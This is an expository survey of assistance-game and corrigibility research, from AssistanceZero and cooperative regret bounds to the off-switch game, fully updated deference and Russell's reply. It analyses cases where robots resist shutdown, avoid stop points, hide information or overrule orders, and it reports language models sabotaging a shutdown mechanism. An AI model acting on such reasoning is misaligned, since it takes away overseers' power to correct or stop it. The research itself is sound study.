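Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained roughly as developers train language models. The first learned to predict a builder's next action and acted when it was confident, like a program that autocompletes code. The second started from the same network and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant. A simulated human needed 245 actions when working alone. These two assistants each saved about five of those actions, and AssistanceZero saved about 65. The comparison somewhat favours AssistanceZero, because it had trained with the same human model and the second assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to imitate.

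The test with real people is therefore more convincing. Each of 16 participants built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that when they corrected a mistake by removing one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero would remove the other misplaced blocks itself.

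Language-model assistants usually learn differently, by predicting text, then imitating examples of good answers, and then adjusting to people's judgements of their responses. Laidlaw and colleagues argued in 2025 that this rewards responses that fool the person judging, and that judging one response at a time discourages a model from asking what the user meant. They proposed making the conversation itself an assistance game, in which the messages are the actions and a written description of a task is $\theta$. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Because the judge would have the description, the assistant would gain by asking questions and gain little by fooling the user. Laidlaw and colleagues haven't built this, and it would need both models to be good stand-ins for people, since the assistant would learn to help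 a simulated user and to satisfy the judge's reading of what that user wanted.

### Learning to cooperate, with a bound

Malik and colleagues can guarantee the best policy for a given human model, while Laidlaw and colleagues give no bound on how far AssistanceZero falls short of the best policy. Neither result covers two players who must learn to cooperate while they interact. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove the first guarantee for that setting that applies to algorithms that run in a reasonable time.

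Their game has $T$ rounds. The person's wish may change in any way from one round to the next, provided the whole sequence of wishes is fixed before the game starts. Each round earns both players a reward between 0 and 1. The assistant sees the reward for what it did but not what another response would have earned. The person can work out both because they know their wish.

The measure is the assistance regret from the 90-mornings example, except that the benchmark is a fraction $\alpha$ of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned.

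For $\alpha=1-1/e$, about 0.63, a pair of algorithms achieves regret that grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithms. If the two players share a code before they start, the rate falls to $T^{1/2}$, which no algorithm can beat by more than logarithmic factors. Both rates are slower than $T$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Halving it takes 16 times as many rounds at the $T^{3/4}$ rate and 4 times as many at the $T^{1/2}$ rate.

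### Where the 63% comes from

It helps to think of the assistant's policy as a menu. Each signal that the person can send is a slot on the menu, and the assistant's response to it is the dish in that slot. The person looks for the dish they like best and sends that signal. If $m_i$ is the dish in slot $i$, the menu $m$ is worth

$$V(m,\theta)=\max_i\; r(i,m_i;\theta)$$

to a person with wish $\theta$. Finding the best pair of policies therefore comes down to finding the best menu for the sequence of wishes.

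There are far too many menus to check one by one, but their values show diminishing returns. Adding cocoa to a menu that offers only coffee is worth at least as much as adding it to one that already offers coffee and tea. Functions with this property are called *submodular*, and fast methods can maximise them approximately.

The method first solves an easier problem, in which a slot may hold a blend of dishes, and then picks one dish for each slot at random. The second step loses some value. Suppose each of $k$ slots holds a $1/k$ share of cocoa. The easier problem counts cocoa as fully available, since the shares add up to 1. But if the method picks each slot's dish independently, cocoa ends up in no slot with probability $(1-1/k)^k$, which is 0.25 for two slots and 0.35 for ten. As the menu gets longer, this probability approaches $1/e$, or about 0.37, which leaves about 63% of the value.

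In general, no fast method can guarantee a better result unless P = NP, because the problem includes maximum coverage as a special case. Suppose each of the assistant's responses satisfies some wishes and not others, and the person has $k$ signals. The assistant can then use at most $k$ different responses, and the best policy uses the $k$ that together satisfy the most wishes. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than a share $1-1/e$ of the best answer is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

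Ananthakrishnan and colleagues extend this to the learning problem. Suppose a pair of algorithms ran in polynomial time per round and achieved low regret for some $\alpha$ above $1-1/e$, where low means growing more slowly than $T$ by some fixed power and only polynomially with the size of the game. Running the pair on randomly drawn wishes and inspecting the policies it learned would then settle coverage puzzles. This would imply that RP = NP, meaning that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP, which few computer scientists believe.

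The obstacle is purely computational. It remains even if a single planner controls both players and knows how often each wish occurs, but it arises only in large games. With three wishes, two mugs and three drinks, there are just 72 pairs of policies, and a computer could check them all.

### Steady humans and quick assistants

A good set of policy pairs helps only if both players follow the same pair. In the algorithm, the person imagines controlling both players, uses the wishes so far to choose the next pair of policies, and plays the human half. The assistant doesn't know which pair the person has chosen, so it keeps a separate record for each signal and learns by trial and error which response works best.

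The regret of the two together is then at most the regret of the imagined planner, plus what the assistant loses while adapting each time the planner changes policy. So the person should change policy rarely and the assistant should adapt quickly. An assistant that follows $p$ changes over $T$ rounds loses about $\sqrt{Tp}$. The person's algorithm changes policy about $\sqrt T$ times, so the assistant loses about $\sqrt{T\cdot\sqrt T}=T^{3/4}$, which is the slower rate.

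The faster rate comes from announcing each change of policy. Before the first round, the players agree on a random string of signals that means "new policy coming", and on which further strings stand for which policies. Suppose they expect to play 10,000 mornings with two mugs and three drinks. The opening string then takes 27 mornings and the string for the policy takes another four, so for about a month after each change, the person chooses mugs to spell out the code, regardless of which drink they want. The code adds little regret in the long run, because its length grows only with the logarithm of $T$. Whether two players can reach the faster rate without agreeing on anything beforehand is an open question.

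### What the guarantee is worth

No real person will behave like this, and the assistant can't make them. The assistant's half of the bound should still be of some use, because the assistant learns to respond well to whatever signals the person sends, as long as their meaning doesn't change too often. But if the person puts out mugs at random, the best the assistant can learn is which single drink to serve.

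The benchmark is also lower than it sounds. In the example of the 90 mornings, the best pair served the right drink two-thirds of the time, and 63% of that is 0.42, a modest improvement on the 0.33 from always serving coffee. In other cases, the guarantee is worse than ignoring the mugs. Suppose there are two mugs, and the person wants coffee on 80% of mornings and tea on the rest. The best pair is always right, so the guarantee is 0.63 a morning, while a robot that always makes coffee scores 0.8. The algorithms may well do better than their guarantee, but in this example their regret against the 63% benchmark could vanish even if they scored 0.37 a morning less than the best pair forever.

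The long-run guarantee can take a very large number of rounds to become useful. With two mugs and three drinks, and with the bound's unspecified constants set to 1, the bound guarantees an average shortfall below 0.1 only after about eight trillion rounds, or about 400 million with the shared code. Worst-case bounds are often very pessimistic, and this one is valuable because it shows that learning to cooperate is possible at all in reasonable computing time.

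The assumption that the wishes are fixed in advance excludes some ordinary behaviour, such as wanting tea today because yesterday's coffee was too strong. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that if an adversary can choose each wish after seeing how the players have behaved, no algorithm can guarantee that they do as well as the best fixed pair. With three wishes and two mugs, the adversary can always choose a wish that the players will get right at most half the time, whereas the best fixed pair would have been right two-thirds of the time. The same argument works against the 63% benchmark only with five or more wishes. Real people aren't adversaries, so this result is more a limit on what can be proved than a prediction of how well the players would do in practice.

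The most important assumption for the question of inferred wishes is that the assistant sees the reward. The robot in the original CIRL game never does, so it could serve the wrong drink forever after mixing up the mug code. This assistant would see a reward of 0 and try another drink. The guarantee doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the assistant corrects its mistakes using the reward signal and not an inference from behaviour. A real assistant would have to infer the reward from something the person does, such as giving a rating or finishing the cup, which would again require a human model.

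## Why would an uncertain robot let a person overrule it?

A person can also correct a robot by switching it off, as long as the robot lets them. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason not to. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so even without a survival instinct, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee does better if it first disables its off switch.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that a robot can have an incentive to let a person switch it off if its goal is to serve that person and it is unsure what they want.

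### Act, stop or wait

Suppose the robot is thinking of throwing out the person's old coffee machine and installing a new one. The plan is worth $U$ to the person, who knows $U$. The robot has only a belief about it, and three possible moves:

- act at once without giving the person a say, which is worth $U$;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- propose the plan and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off.

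A rational person allows the plan if $U$ is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so waiting earns $\max(U,0)$. If the robot doesn't wait, the best it can expect is the larger of $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and 0. The value of waiting is the difference:

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

This is never negative. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as $U$ and at least as large as 0, so its average is at least as large as both $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and 0. Subtracting each in turn gives

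$$\Delta=\min\big(\mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)],\ \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\big).$$

The first term is the harm the person's veto prevents, compared with acting at once. The second is the benefit their permission brings, compared with switching off. If the robot thinks $U$ could have either sign, both terms are positive and waiting is strictly best. If it is sure of the sign, one term is zero and waiting gains nothing.

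Suppose the robot gives the plan a 0.7 chance of being worth +10 and a 0.3 chance of being worth −20 because the old machine has sentimental value. Acting is worth $7-6=1$ and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 7, because the person would let the robot go ahead if the plan were good and switch it off if the plan were bad.

This works only because the person's decision depends on $U$. If lightning hit the off switch with some fixed probability, waiting would sometimes lead to acting and sometimes to stopping, which on average can't be better than always choosing the better of the two. An earlier proposal by Nate Soares and colleagues altered the robot's utility function so that it would allow people to switch it off, but this could at best make the robot indifferent to being switched off. In the off-switch game, the robot has a reason to keep the switch working, because it learns from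 a press that it was about to make a mistake.

### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Nobody would want the toddler to have an off switch for the car.

Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting for the coffee-machine verdict is then worth

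$$0.7\times10\,(1-e)-0.3\times20\,e=7-13e,$$

which beats acting as long as $e$ is below 6/13, or 46%. The robot should wait even for someone whose judgement is only a little better than a coin toss. But that tolerance disappears quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting, if the person never errs | Value of waiting, if they err 5% of the time | Error rate above which the robot acts alone |
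|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 6.35 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 8.45 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.40 | 2% |

The calculation uses the robot's own probability that the plan is good, so a robot that is confident enough has no reason to defer, even if its confidence is unjustified. Suppose the true probability is 0.7, the robot puts it at 0.99, and the person errs 5% of the time. The robot computes an expected payoff of 9.7 for acting and 9.40 for waiting, so it acts alone. At the true probability, the expected payoff is 1 for acting and 6.35 for waiting.

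A robot that is certain of $U$ never gains by waiting for a person to decide, and it expects to lose if there is any chance that the person will decide wrongly. It therefore defers only to someone it believes is infallible.

Real people probably err more often when less is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also analyse a noisily rational person, who allows the plan with probability $\pi(U)=1/(1+e^{-\beta U})$. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the value of waiting is

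$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,\Pr(\text{the person overrules the robot's best guess}).$$

The first term is what the robot gains because the person's decisions track $U$. This gain grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the slope $\pi'$, which measures how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow a plan as the plan gets better. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random, like the lightning.

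If that slope is negative on average, the robot should never wait. A robot that uses the craving model, in which people tend to choose what they don't want, would compute a negative slope and ignore the off switch. So the argument for deference, like reward inference, depends on a roughly correct human model.

A designer can get more deference, up to a point, by making the robot less sure of itself than the evidence warrants, but this makes the robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy hint about each customer's preferences. It earned most when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. More uncertainty made it more likely to wait but reduced what it earned. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from, because a very uncertain robot can't tell which plan is worth proposing.

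In the model, the off switch is also the robot's only source of information about $U$. If the robot could get the same information elsewhere, it might disable the switch, learn about $U$ that way, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on both where the robot's information comes from and how well calibrated the robot is. A robot that has already learned everything it can from the person has no reason to wait for their decision, which is known as the problem of fully updated deference.

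### Which mistakes matter

The normal distribution and the smooth error curve are convenient but often unrealistic. For example, if a plan will be either welcome or disastrous, the robot's belief about its value won't follow a bell curve. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) drop both assumptions in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* and allow any belief and any pattern of errors. They find that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the chance that the plan is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and how often the person decides correctly in each of those two cases.

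For the coffee machine, let $v$ be the share of good plans that the person wrongly stops and $f$ the share of bad ones that they wrongly allow. Waiting is then worth $7(1-v)-6f$. (The theorem as printed swaps the chance of a wrong decision for that of a right one in the last term. The proof has it correctly.)

If the person stops every bad plan but also half of the good ones, waiting is worth 3.5, well above the 1 from acting. If the person allows everything, waiting is worth 1, the same as acting, so asking neither helps nor hurts. If the person refuses everything, waiting is worth 0, and the robot does better to act without asking.

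Wängberg and colleagues get this result by treating a fallible person as a rational player whose utility function is sometimes reversed. Later critics call this unrealistic, and it is unrealistic as psychology. But the person here has only two options, so every mistake is a choice of the worse one, and a reversed utility function can represent it.

### Learning when to ask

So far the robot's belief has come from nowhere in particular. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have the robot learn it from a record of the person's past choices. They find much the same pattern:

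| | Robot is certain | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person never errs | Waiting ties with the best alternative | Waiting is best |
| Person sometimes errs | Waiting is never best | It depends on the balance between the two |

Benavoli and colleagues then simulated the game 1,000 times, giving the robot 30 noisy choices each time. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the person's utility never deferred. Robots that kept a probability distribution sometimes deferred, and how crudely they approximated the distribution made little difference. The researchers count ordinary neural networks among the models that give only a single estimate, and advise against building assistants on them.

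Benavoli and colleagues also drop the assumption that asking carries no penalty. With any penalty, a robot that is certain never asks, even if the person is infallible. An uncertain robot asks only if the value of waiting exceeds the penalty. In the coffee-machine example, a robot that is 99% confident gains just 0.2 from consulting a perfect judge, so a penalty of 0.3 is enough to stop it. They conclude that people who value their control shouldn't penalise a robot for asking. That is sensible up to a point, but interruptions take up people's time, and a robot that ignored this would ask about everything.

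### Options a person cannot rank

All of these models also assume that the person can rank any two options. Someone may prefer the taste of coffee but sleep better after tea, and have no settled way to weigh taste against sleep. If they have to choose on a questionnaire, they may say coffee today and tea tomorrow.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that such a person looks irrational to a robot that assumes a single scale of value. The robot treats their changes of mind as errors. Since a robot defers less to people who seem to err more, the questionnaire can take away some of their control even though they made no mistake. The usual way of training language models has this flaw, because people have to pick the better of two answers and can't say that neither is better.

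The remedy is to accept "I can't choose" as an answer and have the robot learn a separate utility function for each consideration, such as taste and sleep. The robot can then call one option better only if it dominates the other, for instance by being better on every count. Deferring to a rational person is still never dominated under this rule, but the result is weaker than before because waiting may be better for taste while acting is better for sleep. In that case, the robot may wait but doesn't have to.

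The same paper proposes a different basis for obedience. It cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. If obeying a shutdown instruction is worth some finite amount, a valuable enough task will outweigh it. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give the instruction *lexical priority*, which means the robot first compares its options by whether they obey the instruction and considers the task only to break ties.

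A robot that ranks obedience strictly above its other goals would obey even if it were certain that the person was wrong, which uncertainty alone can't achieve. The usual problem with such lexical rankings is that the robot may never act on the lower-ranked goals. If checking again for a missed instruction always slightly reduces the risk of disobedience, the robot should keep checking and never get to a task such as making coffee. It also has to recognise what counts as an instruction.

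### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that even a perfectly rational person may do better with a robot that sometimes acts without asking.

In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, which only they know. The robot has some code that is written for one version or the other, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

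| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the robot always waits, the person learns nothing about the code. Their best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which earns 1 on average. If the robot instead runs the older code at once and waits only when it has the newer code, the person can infer that the code is new when it waits, and they agree only if their computer can run it. This earns 7/4 on average, more than any other pair of policies.

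Garber and colleagues prove that the robot can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. They also show that, between these extremes, the best robot can defer less when the person knows more. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the best robot always waits when the person can see only the first digit of the version number. Once the person can see the whole number, the best robot runs one of its two types of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but a person on version 1.1 now sometimes loses 2 with no chance to object.

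Better communication can also make the robot defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which the robot goes from always deferring to almost never deferring when it is given one extra message it can send. If it can send enough messages to describe everything it sees, however, it can always defer without loss.

These games are designed so that when a robot acts alone, it does so for the person's benefit. That is reassuring only if the payoffs capture everything the person cares about. Garber and colleagues point out that they may not, in which case a designer might prefer a robot that always waits, even if its payoff is slightly lower. They leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

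A robot that waits for a person's decision may still influence it by controlling what the person sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) find three reasons why a robot might hide information from a person even when it fully shares their goals.

The robot may hide something to pass on what it knows. For example, a person may be choosing a software version from a list when only the robot knows which versions will work on their machine. If the robot has no other way to tell them, its best move is to remove the versions that won't work. It loses this incentive if it can explain instead, as long as explaining has no downside and the person understands.

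The robot may also hide information to learn what the person wants. Suppose someone is choosing between two computers that differ only in a detail, while the robot needs to know whether they prefer a different type of machine altogether. The robot can find out by making one of the two look like that other type and seeing which one the person picks. It doesn't need to do this if the person can state their preferences, or considers what the robot will learn when making the choice.

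The third reason is *to prevent mistakes*, and better communication doesn't remove it. For example, a person must pick one of two settings. The better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, and the worse one is worth 0. The robot can show them a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which setting is better. A noisily rational person with $\beta=1$ earns 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. When the manual shows that only 1 is at stake, they choose wrongly 27% of the time. With the summary, the expected stake is always 4, so they choose wrongly less than 2% of the time.

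This last result depends heavily on the noise formula. Nobody has shown that people choose between two settings more carefully because they don't know how much is at stake. A robot that took the formula literally would have a reason to keep people uninformed, but that reason would come from its model of people rather than from how they actually behave.

### Listening without obeying

The original argument treats waiting as a way to gather information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning exactly analogous to his. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that this reasoning fails in two places.

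Good's theorem covers agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Other agents may rationally refuse free information. An agent whose decision rule gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence because it could be misleading, and a designer might well want a robot that is cautious in this way. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a sensible robot should allow for the chance that it will update wrongly. Neth shows that this alone can sometimes make it rational to turn information down.

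Neth's second argument grants all of Good's assumptions and drops only the robot's perfect access to what the person wants. Adapting an example of Russell's, he imagines a robot that is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always accurate. Now let her answer be misleading with probability $\epsilon$, because the robot mishears her or because she is deceiving herself. Asking is then worth

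$$0.9\,(1-\epsilon)\times45-0.1\,\epsilon\times5=40.5-41\epsilon,$$

so the robot books without asking if $\epsilon$ is above about 1.2%.

The arithmetic is the same as for the fallible judge of coffee machines, but Neth draws a further conclusion from it. Good's theorem still holds for this robot, so it doesn't expect to do worse by hearing Alice's answer, but it does expect to do worse by being bound by it. At $\epsilon=0.02$, a "no" from Alice still leaves a 16% chance that she would like the hotel. Because she would gain much more from a good booking than she would lose from a bad one, the robot would hear the "no" and book anyway. A robot can therefore learn from a person's answer without deferring to it. Here it would defer if $\epsilon$ were below about 1.2%, but only complete trust in the answer guarantees that it would defer whatever it believed beforehand.

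A robot in this position may be right not to defer, as with the toddler. Neth accepts that it acts rationally by its own standards, and that this looks fine if its prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to specify what people want. If the robot's obedience depends on its prior over what people want, designers have to get that prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

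This is a sound objection to any claim that uncertainty guarantees deference, but it is less clear how often deference would fail when it matters most. Neth worries about a robot with a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. Suppose the robot assigns such a plan a 99% chance of being worth 10 and a 1% chance of being worth −10,000. It will wait for the decision of anyone who errs less than 9% of the time, and switch itself off if the only available judge errs more often. It never acts alone, because the possible loss is so large. The danger comes from a robot that is confident nobody much minds the colour of the sky, or one that doesn't consider the possibility that people do.

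## What if the truth is something the robot never considered?

Bayes' rule can only move probability among the reward functions that a robot started with. If the robot gives zero probability to the idea that people mind an orange sky, no amount of protest will raise that probability, even if the robot is unsure about everything else.

### When disobedience pays

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order from a person at every step and may follow it or do something else. The person's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as a drink's strength and price, and the robot has to learn the weights $\theta$ from the orders.

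The robot's *obedience* is the probability that its action $a_n$ at step $n$ is the one the person ordered, $o_n$:

$$\mathcal O_n=\Pr(a_n=o_n).$$

Its *autonomy advantage* is the extra reward that the person can expect because the robot used its own judgement:

$$\Delta_n=\mathbb E\big[R(s_n,a_n)-R(s_n,o_n)\big].$$

A robot that always obeys has an obedience of 1 and an autonomy advantage of 0, so a robot can only do better by sometimes disobeying. The coffee drinker with $\beta=1$, for whom coffee is worth 1 and tea 0, orders coffee on 73% of mornings and tea, by mistake, on the rest. An obedient robot averages 0.73 a morning. A robot that has worked out what they want serves coffee every day and earns 1, so its obedience is 0.73 and its autonomy advantage is 0.27.

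If the robot's model is correct, its autonomy advantage is never negative. As in apprenticeship learning, the optimal robot takes the action with the highest reward under the average $\theta$ of its belief. The ordered action is always one of its options, so it disobeys only when it expects another action to be better. It always obeys a perfectly rational person, because that person's order is always best. With a less rational person, the autonomy advantage is eventually larger but takes longer to reach, because the orders are noisier evidence about $\theta$.

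All of this depends on the robot's model being right. Suppose a person chooses between two cups of coffee each morning. One tastes better, which is worth 1 to them, and one is decaf, which is worth 2. On 70% of mornings, the same cup is both. The person never makes a mistake and always orders the decaf. A robot whose model includes taste but not caffeine sees them order the tastier cup 70% of the time, infers that they want the tastier cup and make a mistake on the other mornings, and serves the tastier cup every day. On 30% of mornings it overrules a correct order, which gains the person 1 and loses them 2. Its autonomy advantage is therefore −0.3, meaning the person would have been better off with a robot that followed orders.

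### Too many features or too few

Milli and colleagues simulated this kind of mistake with 10 actions and 10 features. They drew the person's weights at random at the start of each run and each action's features at random at every step. The simulated person was noisily rational. The robot used the maximum-likelihood estimate of the weights, which is the set of weights that made the orders so far most probable.

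A robot with irrelevant extra features was more obedient than one with the correct list, but its autonomy advantage was still positive and eventually reached the maximum. A robot with missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and its autonomy advantage could be negative. This makes sense because a robot can learn from experience that a feature has a weight of zero, but it can't learn the weight of a feature it doesn't have. Extra features also give it more ways to make sense of a puzzling order. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err towards a more complex model, which is good advice but only helps with features somebody has thought of.

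They also found that the theoretically best robot, which averages over its whole belief, is less safe than the maximum-likelihood robot. The maximum-likelihood robot obeys its first order whenever any set of weights would make that order the best choice. The averaging robot may refuse, because its prior can outweigh a single order. If the designer gets the person's noise level wrong, the maximum-likelihood robot still takes the same actions, since the error only rescales the weights, but the averaging robot may act differently.

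This suggests a way to detect missing features. During a trial period of ten orders, the robot obeys each one and works out whether it would have obeyed if that had been the first order it ever received. If its model has the right features, the robot would nearly always have obeyed. If it would have refused too often, it concludes that features are missing and keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise it begins to use its own judgement. In the simulations, a robot with this test outperformed one without it when features were missing, and did just as well when they weren't.

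For example, suppose ten coffees differ only in strength, as far as the robot knows. Under a weighted sum, the best one must be either the strongest or the weakest. If the person orders a medium one, they either made a mistake or care about something the robot hasn't considered.

But the test is least sensitive when the model is nearly complete. With ten options that differ at random, nine features are enough to make any option the best choice under some set of weights, so a robot that lacks only one of ten features would always pass. This may do little harm if all ten features matter about equally, but the missing feature could be the most important.

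### A sign error

A programmer can also get the reward function wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the robot chooses between a risky plan and a safe one. The person's parameter $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The risky plan is worth $2-52\theta$. In one robot out of ten, a sign error changes this to $2+52\theta$, and the robot is unaware of the error.

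| | Risky plan, if θ = 0 | Risky plan, if θ = 1 | Safe plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is worth to the person | 2 | −50 | 1 |
| What the faulty robot computes | 2 | 54 | 1 |

The faulty robot carries out the risky plan whatever the person orders. Half the time $\theta$ is 1, so there is a 5% chance overall of losing 50, which takes 2.5 off the average. Nothing in the game is worth more than 2, so the person can't make up the loss. With perfect orders the average is

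$$0.9\times1.5+0.05\times2-0.05\times50=-1.05.$$

(Carey chose the numbers to make the point. With the same payoffs, the average would be positive if fewer than about 6% of robots had the error.)

An off switch doesn't help. Suppose the person can order the robot to shut down after it has started the risky plan, and shutting down is worth 0. The faulty robot is as unsure about $\theta$ as a working one, and in the off-switch game this uncertainty gave the robot a reason to defer. Here it doesn't, because the robot calculates that the plan is worth at least 2 whichever value $\theta$ has. The robot might learn something about $\theta$ from the order, but nothing about the sign.

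Programmers could instead hard-code the robot to stop when told. The person can then order the safe plan and stop any robot that starts the risky one. The person earns 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

The fix fails if the robot can carry out the plan without passing through the point where the stop command works. The faulty robot accounts for having to stop there if told to, so it avoids that point, and the average is negative again.

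Carey tries two ways of changing this incentive. One is to give the robot a large reward for shutting down, but then the working robots shut down too, and nobody benefits. The other is Armstrong's *utility indifference*, which makes the reward for shutting down equal to what the robot expected to get by carrying on. In Carey's simple version, the robot's behavior then depends on trivial details. It lets the person stop it if avoiding the button would bring a slight net loss, but avoids the button if doing so would bring a slight gain, perhaps because it can use the button's parts for something else.

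The ten-order trial doesn't catch every error of this kind either. A robot that can't tell decaf from ordinary coffee would record both as "coffee". If the person orders decaf ten times, the robot records ten orders for coffee, its model explains all of them, and it passes the test. It then serves ordinary coffee from that day on. In Carey's version of the example, the action the robot can't distinguish from another could even be shutting down.

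Carey wants the off switch to depend on one small module that programmers can check thoroughly, so that the switch works even if the prior, the reward function and the list of actions all contain mistakes. The robot must also have no reason to remove or avoid the module. Later proposals address both requirements. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent separate objectives for deferring to people and for keeping the switch within their reach, and ranks both above the task. Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) looks for ways to construct goals that give an AI no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper changes to its goals. Both proposals give up the most attractive feature of the off-switch game, where deference followed from uncertainty and nobody had to program it separately.

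### When there is nothing left to learn

A robot without programming errors may also stop deferring once it has learned enough. The best-known statement of this objection is Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, a wiki page from about 2017.

It describes an AI that considers three possible reward functions. Suppose they are for coffee, tea and cocoa. The right drink is worth 10 if the robot makes it and 7 if the person does, and a wrong drink is worth 0. The robot starts making coffee, sees the person reach for the off switch, and rules coffee out. Tea and cocoa are now equally likely. If the robot guesses, or makes half of each, the expected value is 5. If it lets the person switch it off and make their own drink, the expected value is 7. So far, the robot should defer, even though it makes better drinks than the person.

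But the robot can also stay out of reach, find out which drink the person wants, and then make it. That is worth 10, or a little less if finding out takes effort. A robot that anticipates this will resist the switch while it is still uncertain, because of what it expects to know later.

Arbital argues that designers would undermine the robot's reason for deferring if they made it believe that it can't learn any more by watching. The robot lets the person take over because it expects them to act on the true reward function, and if they do, it can learn by watching them. Uncertainty that nothing can resolve doesn't help either, because the robot will optimise the average of the reward functions that remain.

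If the person wants tea or cocoa, the robot's resistance may be high-handed, but it gets them a better drink than they would have made themselves. The outcome is much worse if they want water. The robot will still settle on tea or cocoa, depending on which fits their behaviour better, and keep avoiding the switch. The objection is therefore most serious in the same circumstances as Carey's, when the truth isn't among the robot's hypotheses.

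Small changes to the off-switch game can also stop a robot from deferring. A forum post, *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, relaxes three of the game's assumptions one at a time: that there is one round, that the person is rational, and that asking them carries no penalty.

If there are 100 rounds and two possible plans, and the person orders the robot to shut down after its first proposal, the robot learns only that the first plan is bad. The second plan may be good and there are 99 rounds left, so the robot stays on and proposes it. The post fixes this problem by letting the person say "wait" as well as "shut down". If the person could have said "wait" but said "shut down" instead, the robot can infer that nothing else it might do is worth staying on for.

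That inference works only if the person is rational, and people are bad at judging long, complicated plans. The robot could ask about one small step at a time, but then it would interrupt the person before picking up each mug. If questions burden the person, the best robot sometimes acts without asking.

According to the post, the way these robots fail is somewhat reassuring. They mostly pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to go ahead with the plan the person has just refused. A commenter replies that human irrationality is a smaller problem than the post suggests, since a robot can allow for mistakes if it knows exactly how people make them. The commenter thinks the serious problems come from a wrong model of people or a prior that leaves out what they value. The commenter also doubts that small steps are easy to judge, because nobody could tell from the individual bits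 a computer sends over the internet whether the whole message was harmful.

### Russell's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky is one of the main proponents of this objection. Stuart Russell, who helped invent CIRL, answered it in an exchange with him. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records both sides.

Russell says that a robot can become certain of a terrible reward function only if its prior ruled out everything else, which a sensible designer would never allow. With a broad prior, the robot will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He thinks the same reasoning applies to staying on to learn more. If staying on might do harm, for example because the robot is blocking a railway line, the robot has a reason to ask first, and if staying on is guaranteed to be harmless, there is nothing to worry about.

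He adds that the prior doesn't have to contain the exact truth. If it contains a reward function that would give people 99.9% of what they could have had, the robot will probably still do far better for them than they would do alone.

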